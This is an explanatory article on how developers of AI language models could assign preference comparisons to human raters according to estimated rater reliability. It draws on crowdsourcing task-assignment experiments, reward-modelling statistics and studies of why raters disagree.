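# Assigning preference comparisons to human raters by estimated reliability

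## What assigning comparisons to raters means

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to compare answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, which together make up a comparison, and picks the better answer. The company then trains a model on many thousands of these choices. Assigning comparisons by estimated reliability means that software decides which rater gets which comparison using an estimate of how trustworthy each rater's choices are, instead of assigning comparisons at random or letting raters choose their own.

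Researchers in crowdsourcing, the practice of giving small jobs to large numbers of people online, have built systems of this kind for more than a decade. They mostly studied jobs with correct answers, such as checking a fact or deciding whether two product listings describe the same thing. Preferences often have no correct answer, so it is unclear how much of that work applies to them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training, uses as an example a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it's good to check recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's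 answer.

Who should judge this comparison depends on what the developer wants the label (the rater's recorded choice) for. Suppose Ana and Ben are both available. Ana follows South African news and knows that Ramaphosa replaced Zuma in 2018. Ben doesn't, and he dislikes padded answers. If the developer cares about factual accuracy, Ana should get the comparison. If the developer wants to know whether people find GPT-4's reminder tiresome, Ben's opinion counts as much as Ana's, and they can disagree without either being wrong.

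### From a choice to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. They then train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

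The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If GPT-4's answer scores 2 and Flan's scores 1, the gap is 1 and GPT-4's answer has a 73% chance of winning. The chance is 50% with no gap and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the chance, because the formula uses only the gap.

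The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A label that contradicts the current scores moves them more than a label that agrees with them, 2.7 times as much when the two scores differ by 1 and about 20 times as much when they differ by 3. This helps correct wrong scores, but it also means that a careless click on an obvious comparison can significantly distort the scores, while careless clicks on close comparisons mostly cancel out.

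Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the starting model is. Those scores go into the same Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer adjusts the language model directly.

With either method, the information about what people prefer comes from the labels, and bad labels are hard to fix later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a training team can probably do only a limited amount once the labels have arrived, and cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise presumably comes from people like Ben and Ana disagreeing in good faith.

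### Where people still do the judging

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes developers buying them from specialist vendors, who deliver in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small, and much of the early data may be thrown away. Many teams new to RLHF therefore skip human data and have an AI model judge instead. In research, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) took its preference labels from Qwen 3 235B, a large open model. In mathematics and coding, developers can often do without either kind of judge because a program can check whether the answer is right.

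Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In his lecture slides, he says that AI-generated preference data performs comparably in academic work, but that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. This is one well-informed observer's account and not a disclosure by the labs, but it suggests that human comparisons still matter to the companies with the most money to spend on alternatives.

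*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human judgements on where advertisements sit in a chatbot's answers. Strong general-purpose models that were only prompted to act as judges did not reliably recover people's preferences. Qwen3-8B, a small model, started as the weakest judge, but after training on the human comparisons it performed significantly above the range of the frontier models. The preferences could therefore be learned, but human judgements had to be collected first. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also starts from human annotations, which it uses to teach AI agents how to handle private information.

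If that pattern holds more widely, most of the comparisons that still go to people depend on taste or social judgement. Nobody has an answer key for these comparisons, which makes it harder to apply quality-control methods from crowdsourcing.

### Pull, push and assignment on arrival

Crowdsourcing researchers distinguish between pull assignment, in which people choose tasks from an open list, and push assignment, in which the system decides who gets which task. *CrowdSTAR* (2014) credits this distinction to Edith Law and Luis von Ahn.

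Suppose a developer using pull assignment posts six comparisons for raters to choose from. Ben logs on first and takes the ones about a limerick, a recipe and the South African president, because they look short. Ana arrives an hour later and is left with a tax question, a bug in some Python code and a condolence letter. *Pick-A-Crowd* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2013) describes this method as simple and fast, since any available worker can take any task, but criticizes it because a more knowledgeable worker may lose a task just by being slower to click.

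Under push assignment the system needs to know something about Ana and Ben before it sends them anything. The prototype that ul Hassan, O'Riain and Curry (2013), in *Effects of Expertise Assessment on the Quality of Task Routing*, built for fact-checking tasks about films went through the following steps:

1. Workers rated their own knowledge of each topic.
2. They answered test tasks with known answers.
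3. The system ranked workers for each new task by their record on its topics, and assigned the task accordingly.

With a similar profile of each rater, the system could send Ana the comparisons about the president and tax, and send Ben the one about the Python bug if he writes software. If Ana is on holiday, her two comparisons have to wait until she returns.

Assignment on arrival is a form of push assignment that avoids this wait by picking a task only when a rater asks for work. *QASCA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that ran on top of Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and gives an example with six questions and two per request. The worker requesting work has already answered the third and fifth questions, which leaves four questions and six possible pairs. For each pair, QASCA estimates how good the results would be if this worker answered both questions, and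 it sends the pair with the highest estimate. One more answer from this worker would move the fourth question from 50-50 to 75-25, but would move the first only from 80-20 to about 92-8, so there is less to gain from asking the first again. In the batch of comparisons, Ben would press a button and receive, say, the Python bug and the limerick, while the comparison about the president would be held until someone like Ana logged on.

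Platforms mix pull and push assignment. Workers typically browse a list and choose a job they are eligible for, which is pull assignment (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*). Within the job, the platform typically assigns individual questions at random or in rotation. This is push assignment, but it uses nothing the platform knows about the worker. Any scheme based on reliability has to beat this baseline, and the crowdsourcing experiments test whether pushing tasks to chosen workers helps at all.

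It is unclear which arrangement preference data vendors use. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 knew of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Which comparison, which rater, what weight

A developer with a limited budget has to make three decisions that are easily confused: which comparison to label, who should label it, and how much weight to give the label.

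The choice of comparison depends on where the reward model is still uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that answer A wins. That product is 0.25 for a toss-up and just under 0.05 when p is 95%, so, other things equal, one label on a toss-up gives about as much information as five labels on a near-certainty. A developer whose reward model already favours the answer Ramaphosa at 95% might decide to buy no label for the comparison about the president, from Ana or anyone else.

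A system can choose a rater for a given comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes choosing the comparison ("query selection") from choosing the rater ("teacher selection"). Its method draws pairs at random, and the algorithm chooses only the rater. In assignment on arrival, the system instead chooses a comparison for whichever rater has just logged on. A system can also choose both at once, which Liu, Shi and Sun formulate as a search over every combination of comparison and rater for the one with the most expected information.

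Weighting happens after the labels are collected. The simplest rule is a majority vote, and more elaborate rules give more weight to raters with better records. If Ana has a better record than Ben and they disagree on the comparison about the president, the developer can give Ana's label more weight.

Weighting labels can only partly replace assignment. It can discount Ben's label on the tax question, but it can't recover the money spent on that label or supply the judgement of a tax adviser who never saw the comparison. Weighting also has little data to draw on when few people label each item. In *PrivacyAlign*, each training prompt had two to six annotators, with a median of two. When an item has only two raters and they disagree, a majority vote can't break the tie, so the developer has to rely on an earlier estimate of who is more reliable.

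The crowdsourcing survey treats choosing how many raters to ask as a separate problem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) also separates selecting annotators from validating and aggregating their answers, and reports that existing pipelines handle these matters in "strikingly different ways". These distinctions matter when reading experiments, because if a system picks better comparisons and better raters at the same time and the reward model improves, the improvement alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

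### Two kinds of unreliable rater

All of this requires some notion of what an unreliable rater does. Two simple models are in use, and they describe rather different people.

In the model that Barnett and colleagues use, each rater has a sharpness β, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Papers usually call β "rationality". At β = 0 the rater is flipping a coin, and as β grows the rater picks the higher-scoring answer more and more consistently. Errors fall mostly on close pairs, because a wide enough gap gets through to anyone whose β is above zero. Many systems don't bother with the differences between people: *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) notes that they typically treat all feedback as coming from one rater with one β. The unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every score and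 halving every β predicts the same choices, so β only means something relative to other raters. (DPO papers also use the letter β, for the strength of the penalty on drifting.)

Liu, Wang and colleagues model attention instead. A rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully, and flips a coin on the rest. If p is the chance that a careful rater picks A, then

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

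The share η is the rater's care rate. In the simple version, η is the same for every comparison, so the rater is as likely to answer by coin flip on an obvious pair as on a close one.

Combining the formulas gives the chance that three invented raters pick the higher-scoring answer:

| Rater | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and careful (β = 3, η = 1) | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
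| Less sharp but careful (β = 1, η = 1) | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| Sharp but often careless (β = 3, η = 0.8) | 62% | 90% | 90% |

The less sharp rater makes almost no mistakes when one option is much better than the other, but the careless rater gets about one in ten comparisons wrong however obvious the answer is. Errors on obvious comparisons push a reward model furthest in the wrong direction. The best comparison to send a rater therefore depends on which problem they have, and Barnett and colleagues even find cases where asking a less sharp rater is more informative.

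The models also differ in what counts as an error. The sharpness model uses one set of scores for all raters, so a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer has made a mistake. In the care-rate model, Liu, Wang and colleagues define p as the share of the whole population that prefers A, and treat a careful rater's label as a random draw from that population. Suppose 70% of people like GPT-4's reminder to check recent sources, but Ben reads both answers carefully and does not. His label is a mistake under the sharpness model but not under the care-rate model.

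## What assigned tasks achieved in crowdsourcing

Suppose three workers each get 60% of yes-or-no questions right and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. (All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432.) One worker who gets 90% right does much better for a third of the money. The requester (the person or company paying for the work) would need a majority vote of about 40 of the weaker workers to match that accuracy.

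Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, measure such differences with (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a worker is right. The measure is 0 for someone flipping a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The 60% workers score 0.04 and the 90% worker scores 0.64, so by this measure one label from the 90% worker is worth 16 from the 60% workers. This ratio describes how costs grow as a requester pushes the error rate down, and it holds only up to a constant factor, which is why it differs from the 40 in the vote. A worker who is right just 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because a requester who knew the worker's accuracy could reverse every answer.

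In theory, assigning tasks to the right people could improve results a lot. The experiments used different methods to find those people and different baselines for comparison.

### Matching workers by their interests

The largest reported gain is from Pick-A-Crowd, which did not measure accuracy. Difallah and colleagues recruited more than 170 Mechanical Turk workers to a Facebook app and collected the pages each had liked. They assumed that someone who likes many pages about films will be better at questions about films.

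Their best method borrowed from search engines:

1. The system used the task's description as a search query.
2. It searched all the pages that workers had liked.
3. Each page it found counted as a vote for every worker who liked that page.
4. The system sent the task to the five workers with the most votes and took the majority answer.

The test had 300 image questions on six topics, such as actors and anime characters, and 20 open questions about cricket. The baseline was Mechanical Turk's ordinary pull assignment, using the majority answer from the first three or five workers to take each task. Pull assignment averaged 0.66 with three workers and 0.62 with five, while the matched workers averaged 0.85. That is 19 percentage points above the better baseline, or 29% in relative terms, the figure Difallah and colleagues report.

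Much of this gain comes from the cricket questions, where pull assignment scored 0.004 with three workers and zero with five, while the matched workers scored 0.72. Over the other six topics, pull assignment averaged 0.77 and matching 0.87, a relative gain of about 13%. On anime characters, pull assignment scored higher than matching, 0.94 to 0.84.

Of the 35 workers who tried the cricket questions, 13 got nothing right, while the best worker answered most of them and was right about 90% of the time. One worker commented, "I had no idea what to answer to most questions". Taking whoever clicks first is a very poor way to assign questions when knowledge is this unevenly spread.

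There are two reasons to discount the 29% further. It is the result for the best of ten variants (five matching rules, each with three or five workers), and the weakest variants averaged 0.66, no better than pull. The matched workers also came from the Facebook app, while the baseline used any Mechanical Turk workers who took the task, so the crowds themselves could account for part of the difference. Assigning tasks at random to the app's workers would have been a better comparison.

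Likes were also an inconsistent guide to skill. Workers with more than about 30 relevant likes tended to be accurate, but a short list of likes predicted very little, because many knowledgeable people don't show their interests on Facebook. General reputation was no better a guide. Amazon awards some workers "Masters" status for their past performance. Difallah and colleagues paid these workers $1.00 per task instead of $0.25, but they averaged 0.54, which was lower than the ordinary crowd.

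### Estimating accuracy topic by topic

*iCrowd* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2015) used a record of each worker's answers instead of declared interests. A worker's accuracy could vary widely by topic, which a single figure per worker would have hidden. One worker answered 87.5% of questions about books correctly, but only 17.6% of those about the football World Cup. Another was the most accurate worker at comparing the areas of countries, at 95%, but was close to guessing on basketball, at 52%.

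A worker will rarely have answered many questions on every topic, so iCrowd has to extrapolate. It does so as follows.

1. Before anyone arrives, the system links tasks that resemble each other, for example because their texts share many words or concern the same topic.
2. Each new worker first answers some gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the requester already knows. The system picks gold questions that have links to as many other tasks as possible, and turns away workers who do badly.
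3. As work comes in, the system scores each worker on finished tasks that have no known answer by comparing them with the majority. Suppose three workers with estimated accuracies of 70% split two against one. The majority then has a 70% chance of being right, so the two who agreed each get 0.7 for that task and the dissenter gets 0.3.
4. The system spreads these scores along the links, so that a worker who did well on one question about iPhones gets a higher estimate for other questions about iPhones.
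5. For every unfinished task, it lists the best available workers and then decides which tasks to fill first.

The fourth step is a small optimisation problem. Write a_i for the worker's observed score on task i, p_i for the estimate the system is looking for, and s_ij for the similarity between tasks i and j. Leaving out a normalising factor, the system chooses the estimates that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j)^2 \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (p_i-a_i)^2$$

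The first sum is large when similar tasks get different estimates, and the second is large when the estimates differ from the worker's record. The number α sets their relative weight.

The fifth step needs some care because several tasks may want the same person. Fan and colleagues give an example with four tasks, each needing three answers:

| Task | Best available workers, with estimated accuracy | Average |
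|---|---|---|
| A | w5 (0.75), w4 (0.70), w1 (0.60) | 0.68 |
| B (already has one answer) | w5 (0.85), w3 (0.80) | 0.83 |
| C | w4 (0.85), w2 (0.75), w1 (0.70) | 0.77 |
| D (already has one answer) | w3 (0.70), w1 (0.60) | 0.65 |

Task B has the highest average, so it gets w5 and w3. Tasks A and D each needed one of those two workers, so they have to wait. Task C then gets the remaining three workers. This shortcut doesn't always find the best overall assignment, but finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast enough in general for large batches, and workers won't wait for a long computation. Any worker left without a task gets one that tests them on a topic where their reliability is still uncertain.

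Fan and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions. One had 110 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers, which 25 workers judged as appropriate or not. The other had 360 factual comparisons, such as which of two foods has more calories, answered by 53 workers. They first collected up to ten answers to every question, then replayed the different assignment methods on the stored answers, using three answers per question.

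iCrowd was about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the alternatives, and more than 20 points in some topics. The alternatives included random assignment with a majority vote, random assignment with a more elaborate weighting of workers, and assignment by one average accuracy per worker. The last of these got only 25% of the hunting questions right, because it trusted a worker whose good average came from other subjects.

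iCrowd gained little on questions about cars. The best worker there was 76% accurate, while the best worker in each of the other three comparison topics was above 90%. The system can only pick from the people who turn up.

Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that gave each arriving worker the task that worker was best at. It did only slightly better than using the gold questions alone. Another worker may be better at that task, and assigning it immediately fills one of its three places. A developer who assigns comparisons as raters arrive would face the same problem, since the comparison Ana is best at may not be the one where she would help most.

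The assignment methods ran on stored answers, so this experiment leaves out any effect that depends on workers knowing how the system treats them. The third step would also cause trouble with preferences, because on a question of taste it would lower the scores of people with a minority opinion even if they had read everything carefully.

### Choosing the question whose answer will change most

iCrowd tries to find good workers for each task. QASCA starts from the worker who has just asked for work. Zheng and colleagues have it keep, for each question, a probability for every possible answer, and it chooses questions as follows:

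1. It takes its current estimate of the worker's accuracy, which it gets by comparing the worker's past answers with everyone else's.
2. For each question the worker hasn't seen, it predicts what the worker would say and updates the probabilities as if the worker had said it.
3. It records how far the probability of the leading answer has risen.
4. It sends the questions with the largest rises.

In the earlier example with six questions, the worker is right 75% of the time and the first question stands at 80-20, so the chance that the worker gives the leading answer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. QASCA draws a predicted answer at random with that probability. If it draws the leading answer, the odds become 0.8 × 0.75 to 0.2 × 0.25, or about 92-8. That is a rise of 12 points, compared with 25 for the question at 50-50.

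Using one random draw makes the calculation fast, but it overstates the value of asking about questions that are nearly settled. If the worker gave the other answer to the 80-20 question, the leading answer would still be ahead, at 57%. Since one more label from this 75% accurate worker cannot change the decision, the expected accuracy, averaged over both possible answers, stays at 80%. A label from a 90% accurate worker could change the decision.

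The best assignment also depends on what the requester wants. In some jobs only one answer is of interest, such as "these two listings are the same product". The requester may then care more about precision (the share of reported matches that are real) or about recall (the share of real matches that are reported). The F-score combines the two with a weight the requester chooses. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the best questions to send a worker are the second and fourth if the requester wants accuracy, but the first and second if the requester cares mostly about precision.

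This experiment is the most convincing of the group because it ran live and every system had the same workers. Each time a worker requested a job on Mechanical Turk, six systems picked four questions each, and the worker received all 24 in random order for $0.12. Around 100 workers took part in each of four applications and 193 in the fifth. Each system collected an average of three answers per question. The scores below are percentages.

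| Application | Measure | Random | Best rival system | QASCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two films came out first | Accuracy | 86.4 | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets about companies | Accuracy | 72.2 | 73.8 | 84.6 |
| Whether two product listings match | F-score | 71.1 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Finding positive tweets about Apple | F-score | 80.9 | 83.9 | 95.7 |
| Finding negative tweets about Apple | F-score | 74.7 | 76.0 | 86.7 |

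QASCA beat the best rival by 8 to 12 points and random assignment by 12 to 15. All of the questions had answers that the researchers could check.

MaxMargin, one of the rival methods, picks the questions with the highest expected improvement but ignores who will answer them. It beat random assignment by only 1 to 3 points. On the two applications that Zheng and colleagues scored by accuracy, QASCA was 10 and 11 points ahead of MaxMargin. The main difference in how the two methods choose questions is that QASCA takes the worker into account. This suggests that matching questions to workers produced most of QASCA's gain over random assignment, although the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

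All six systems performed about equally at first, when they had little information about the workers, and QASCA did better than the others as its estimates of the workers improved. In the film application, 97 workers completed 750 jobs, about eight each, so QASCA had an average of around 31 answers per worker to learn from.

### Saving experts for the hard tasks

A system that knows every worker's skills can still assign tasks poorly if it gives each worker their best task as they arrive. Suppose there is one easy task and one hard task. An expert would score 1.0 on the easy one and 0.9 on the hard one, and a novice would score 0.9 and 0.3. If the expert arrives first, the expert gets the easy task and the novice gets the hard one, for a total score of 1.3. Swapping the tasks would raise the total to 1.8.

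Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, solve this by giving each kind of task a penalty that reflects how much other workers could do with the same slot. Their algorithm, the Dual Task Assigner, uses the first share of arrivals (10% in most of their tests) to estimate each worker's skills on different tasks, then calculates the penalties. After that, it gives each arriving worker the task with the highest estimated skill minus penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 on the easy task and none on the hard one, the expert's skill minus penalty is 0.7 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, so the expert gets the hard task. The novice's values are 0.6 and 0.3, so the novice gets the easy one.

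Ho and Vaughan prove that this comes close to the best assignment anyone could have made with full knowledge of the workers' skills and order of arrival. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The requester has a fixed set of tasks, and a limit on how many times each of them needs doing.
- Workers arrive in random order.
- The total number of arrivals is large compared with the number of workers times the number of tasks, which is the number of skills to estimate.
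- No worker is too rare in the first phase.
- The requester can judge the quality of each piece of work quickly and accurately.

The last assumption, that answers can be checked instantly, is reasonable for tasks like finding a company's web address, the kind of job it was meant for. Someone buying preference labels has no such check, and a system that could instantly verify preferences would make the rater unnecessary.

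For their test, Ho and Vaughan created differences in skill among the workers. They asked workers to sort pictures of ellipses into two groups, using examples that led some workers to look at length, others at colour and others at angle. All 612 workers did all eight versions of the task each time they accepted a job, so the researchers could simulate any assignment method afterwards.

The pricing method did best when the tasks ranged from easy to hard. Two greedy methods, which gave each worker the task they seemed best at, were ahead at first, but they ran out of easy tasks and then had to give hard ones to workers who couldn't do them. Even so, the pricing method raised the share of images sorted correctly by less than 6 percentage points over random assignment. When the tasks called for different skills but were equally difficult, the greedy methods did almost as well as the pricing method,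 because there was no conflict over who should do which task.

The participation figures matter as much as the accuracy figures. Of the 612 workers, 268 did one set of tasks and never came back, despite bonuses for completing 25 and 50 sets. Another 53 together did more than half of the 8,000 sets. An assignment system has almost no data for estimating the reliability of workers in the first group and plenty for those in the second.

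In *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (2013), Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan dropped the assumption that the requester can check the quality of work instantly. The requester sees only the workers' labels, and estimates how good each worker is at each kind of task using gold questions, whose correct answers are already known. They prove that their method is close to the best possible, and find that adaptive assignment gives more accurate results at lower cost when the workers are diverse. The method still requires gold questions for every kind of task.

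### Why random assignment can be hard to beat

Against all this stands a result by Karger and colleagues, who prove that under certain conditions clever assignment hardly helps. Its conditions are strict:

- Every task is a yes-or-no question with a correct answer.
- Each worker has the same chance p of being right on every task, so no task is harder than another and nobody is a specialist.
- Workers' errors are independent, and on average they are right more than half the time.
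- Each worker does one batch of limited size for a fixed fee per answer, and may never return. The requester knows nothing about a worker before handing over the batch.

Let q be the average of (2p − 1)² across the crowd. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest flip coins, q is 0.3. To bring the error rate down to ε, the requester needs a number of labels per task that grows as

$$\frac{1}{q}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

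Cutting errors from 10% to 1% doubles the cost, and so does halving q. Random assignment achieves this rate. The requester shuffles the tasks into equal batches before any workers arrive, collects the answers, and gives more weight to workers whose answers agree with everyone else's. Karger and colleagues show that no scheme can improve on this rate for the worst mix of workers with a given q, even if it chooses each new batch based on all the answers so far.

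A system can identify a good worker only from the worker's answers. By then the worker has finished the batch and left, and the system has no information about the next one. It can still choose which tasks to assign, but that also makes little difference because all the tasks are equally hard.

Assignment could still be useful under the theorem, which concerns rates of growth and ignores constant factors. A method that halved the requester's bill would be consistent with it. More importantly, Karger and colleagues say that adaptive schemes can significantly improve accuracy when the requester has a fixed pool of identifiable workers and can choose among them. They conclude that platforms need a good rating system for workers. If a preference data vendor has the same raters every week, its situation is closer to the fixed pool than to a stream of unknown workers.

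The random scheme in the theorem also relies heavily on weighting. With a plain majority vote, random assignment does provably worse. And weighting needs enough overlap between workers before it can tell them apart. If each task gets ℓ labels and each worker does r tasks, the threshold is

$$(\ell-1)(r-1)\,q^2 > 1$$

Karger and colleagues found in simulations that, below this threshold, their method did no better than a majority vote. With three labels per task and q = 0.3, each worker has to do at least 7 tasks to pass the threshold. If every worker is right 60% of the time, q is 0.04 and each has to do at least 314.

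### Spending more on hard tasks

*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) keeps the assumption that workers are fleeting but lets tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. Each task has a number s, the share of perfectly careful workers who would answer yes. A task is clear if s is near 0 or 1 and ambiguous if s is near one half. The correct answer is whatever the majority of the crowd would say. Workers still differ in their accuracy p, and a worker says yes with probability sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

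How clear a task is turns out to follow the same kind of formula as a worker's value:

$$\lambda = (2s-1)^2$$

The number of labels a task needs is proportional to 1/λ. A task on which careful people would split 75-25 has λ = 0.25, so it needs four times as many labels as a unanimous task, which has λ = 1.

A requester who fixes the assignment in advance can't tell which tasks are hard, so every task has to get as many labels as the hardest one needs. An adaptive system collects a few labels on every task, settles the ones where the answer is already clear, and spends the rest of the budget on the others, giving each remaining task more labels in each successive round. The budget it needs depends on the average of 1/λ over all tasks instead of the largest value.

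If half the tasks are unanimous and half split 75-25, the average of 1/λ is 2.5 and the largest is 4, so fixing the assignment in advance costs 1.6 times as much as adapting it. The difference is larger when hard tasks are rare. If nine tasks in ten are unanimous and the tenth splits 60-40, the average is 3.4 and the largest is 25, which is more than seven times as much. These ratios hold only up to constant factors, and the proof that the adaptive method reaches the limit assumes that the requester knows much about the mix of tasks and workers beforehand.

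This gain comes entirely from choosing which tasks get another label. The system in Khetan and Oh's model doesn't choose workers, and it knows no more about each new arrival than in the earlier theorem. Their result supports choosing comparisons well, which a developer can do without knowing anything about individual raters.

A method built for questions with correct answers collects many labels when opinion is divided. If people split 55-45 on a comparison, λ = 0.01, and the system would collect 100 times as many labels as for a unanimous comparison to find out which side has the slight majority. That could be sensible for a factual question that confuses people. For GPT-4's reminder to check recent sources, a developer would probably be happy to learn from a few dozen labels that people are roughly evenly divided.

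### When assignment pays

Taken together, the experiments and proofs point to four conditions for a gain from choosing who does what.

Every experiment here used tasks with known correct answers and scored its results against them. The systems also needed a way to judge correctness while they were running, whether from gold questions, instant quality checks or agreement with the majority. Unlike the question of who South Africa's president is, the question of whether GPT-4's answer is tiresome has no correct answer.

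**Assignment helps most when workers' skills differ and someone available is good at the task.** If every worker is 75% accurate on everything, it makes no difference who gets which task. Cricket shows how much assignment can achieve when a few people know the subject and most don't. The car questions in iCrowd show its limits when nobody is very good. For preference data, assignment probably helps more with specialist comparisons, such as those about tax or Python, than with comparisons of everyday chat.

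Assignment works better when workers return, because a system has to see a person's answers before it can use them to choose that person's later tasks. QASCA had no advantage in its early stages, and Ho and Vaughan note that if every arrival were a new person, any method would amount to random assignment. A system can use interests or credentials instead of past answers, as Pick-A-Crowd did with Facebook likes, but it has no such information about people who haven't declared any.

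**Testing takes up a small share of a worker's answers if the worker does many tasks.** iCrowd used ten gold questions in its tests. If a worker answers those and then does 20 real tasks, a third of the answers have gone on testing. For someone who does 1,000 tasks, it is about 1%. Estimating reliability separately for each topic takes more test questions, and iCrowd found the largest differences between workers at the topic level. Each test question would also take longer if raters were comparing long model answers, because they may need several minutes to read both properly.

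## Deciding what makes a rater reliable

The crowdsourcing systems judged workers by how often they were right. A developer collecting preferences often knows only that two raters picked different answers, and has to work out whether either did a bad job. That depends on why they disagreed. The common reasons are carelessness, missing knowledge, different tastes or values, and having no settled opinion.

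### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that averages a list of numbers. One answer crashes when the list is empty and the other doesn't. Ana and Ben both write Python. Ana reads both functions to the end and picks the one that works, while Ben skims and picks the one with more comments. Ben was careless, so it makes sense to send the comparison to a more careful rater. Giving Ben another two minutes would probably also have worked, since he knows enough Python to spot the crash.

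Extra time doesn't help when the rater lacks the necessary knowledge. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. One answer says yes, and the other correctly warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rater who doesn't know this could read both answers three times and still prefer the more reassuring one. A pharmacist is a better judge, and more ordinary raters may be a poor substitute. Non-experts can outnumber experts in a majority vote, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement.

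Two raters can disagree about tone and both be reliable. Ana likes a plain condolence letter of four sentences, Ben likes a longer and warmer one, and each would choose the same way next week. The developer has to decide whose taste matters. If one user asked for the letter, that user is the best rater. If the developer wants to know what people in general like, it needs a sample of the general population. A professional editor could spot grammatical mistakes, but an editor's preference for short letters is a matter of taste, like Ana's.

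The fourth reason, that a rater has no settled view, is the hardest to handle. Suppose a user asks whether they have a duty to care for an elderly parent who abused them, and the two answers lean in opposite directions. A rater who has never thought about this might pick the first answer on Monday because they focus on the parent's illness, and the second on Thursday because they focus on the abuse. Replacing undecided raters with ones who have firm views would make the labels steadier, but the new raters may lean one way for reasons unrelated to good judgment. Moral philosophers have thought about the question for longer, and they disagree too. It is probably better to let raters answer "unsure", or to ask many people and accept that the result may be close to a tie.

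A single comparison can involve several of these reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid frightening them, and raters who rank these aims differently will prefer different answers. A doctor is the right person to check the accuracy, but has no special authority on how much weight to give reassurance. If a system sends every medical comparison to doctors, the developer gets the doctors' views on both.

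### How much of the disagreement is noise

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref (10,000 comparisons with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 with three to five). Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

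The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. One user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste, not raters' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them.

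In *Consistency is Key*, however, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message is offensive. Workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with each other's 66.7% of the time.

Two different people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answers on 25.8%. These figures would be the same if people had no lasting differences and their second answers didn't depend on remembering the first. On that reasoning, lasting differences between people account for only 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points, a bit less than a quarter. The rest is the kind of inconsistency that also appears when one person answers twice.

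Part of the conflict may come from the tasks, since Abercrombie and colleagues didn't use preference comparisons and deliberately chose items that had divided earlier raters. But the two groups also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues identified how the answers differed and didn't ask any rater to choose again. If Ben has no firm view on length and would pick the 53-word answer today and the 356-word answer tomorrow, his disagreement with Ana still looks like a difference in taste about length. So it seems unsafe to treat the 75% as the share of disagreement that reflects stable preferences.

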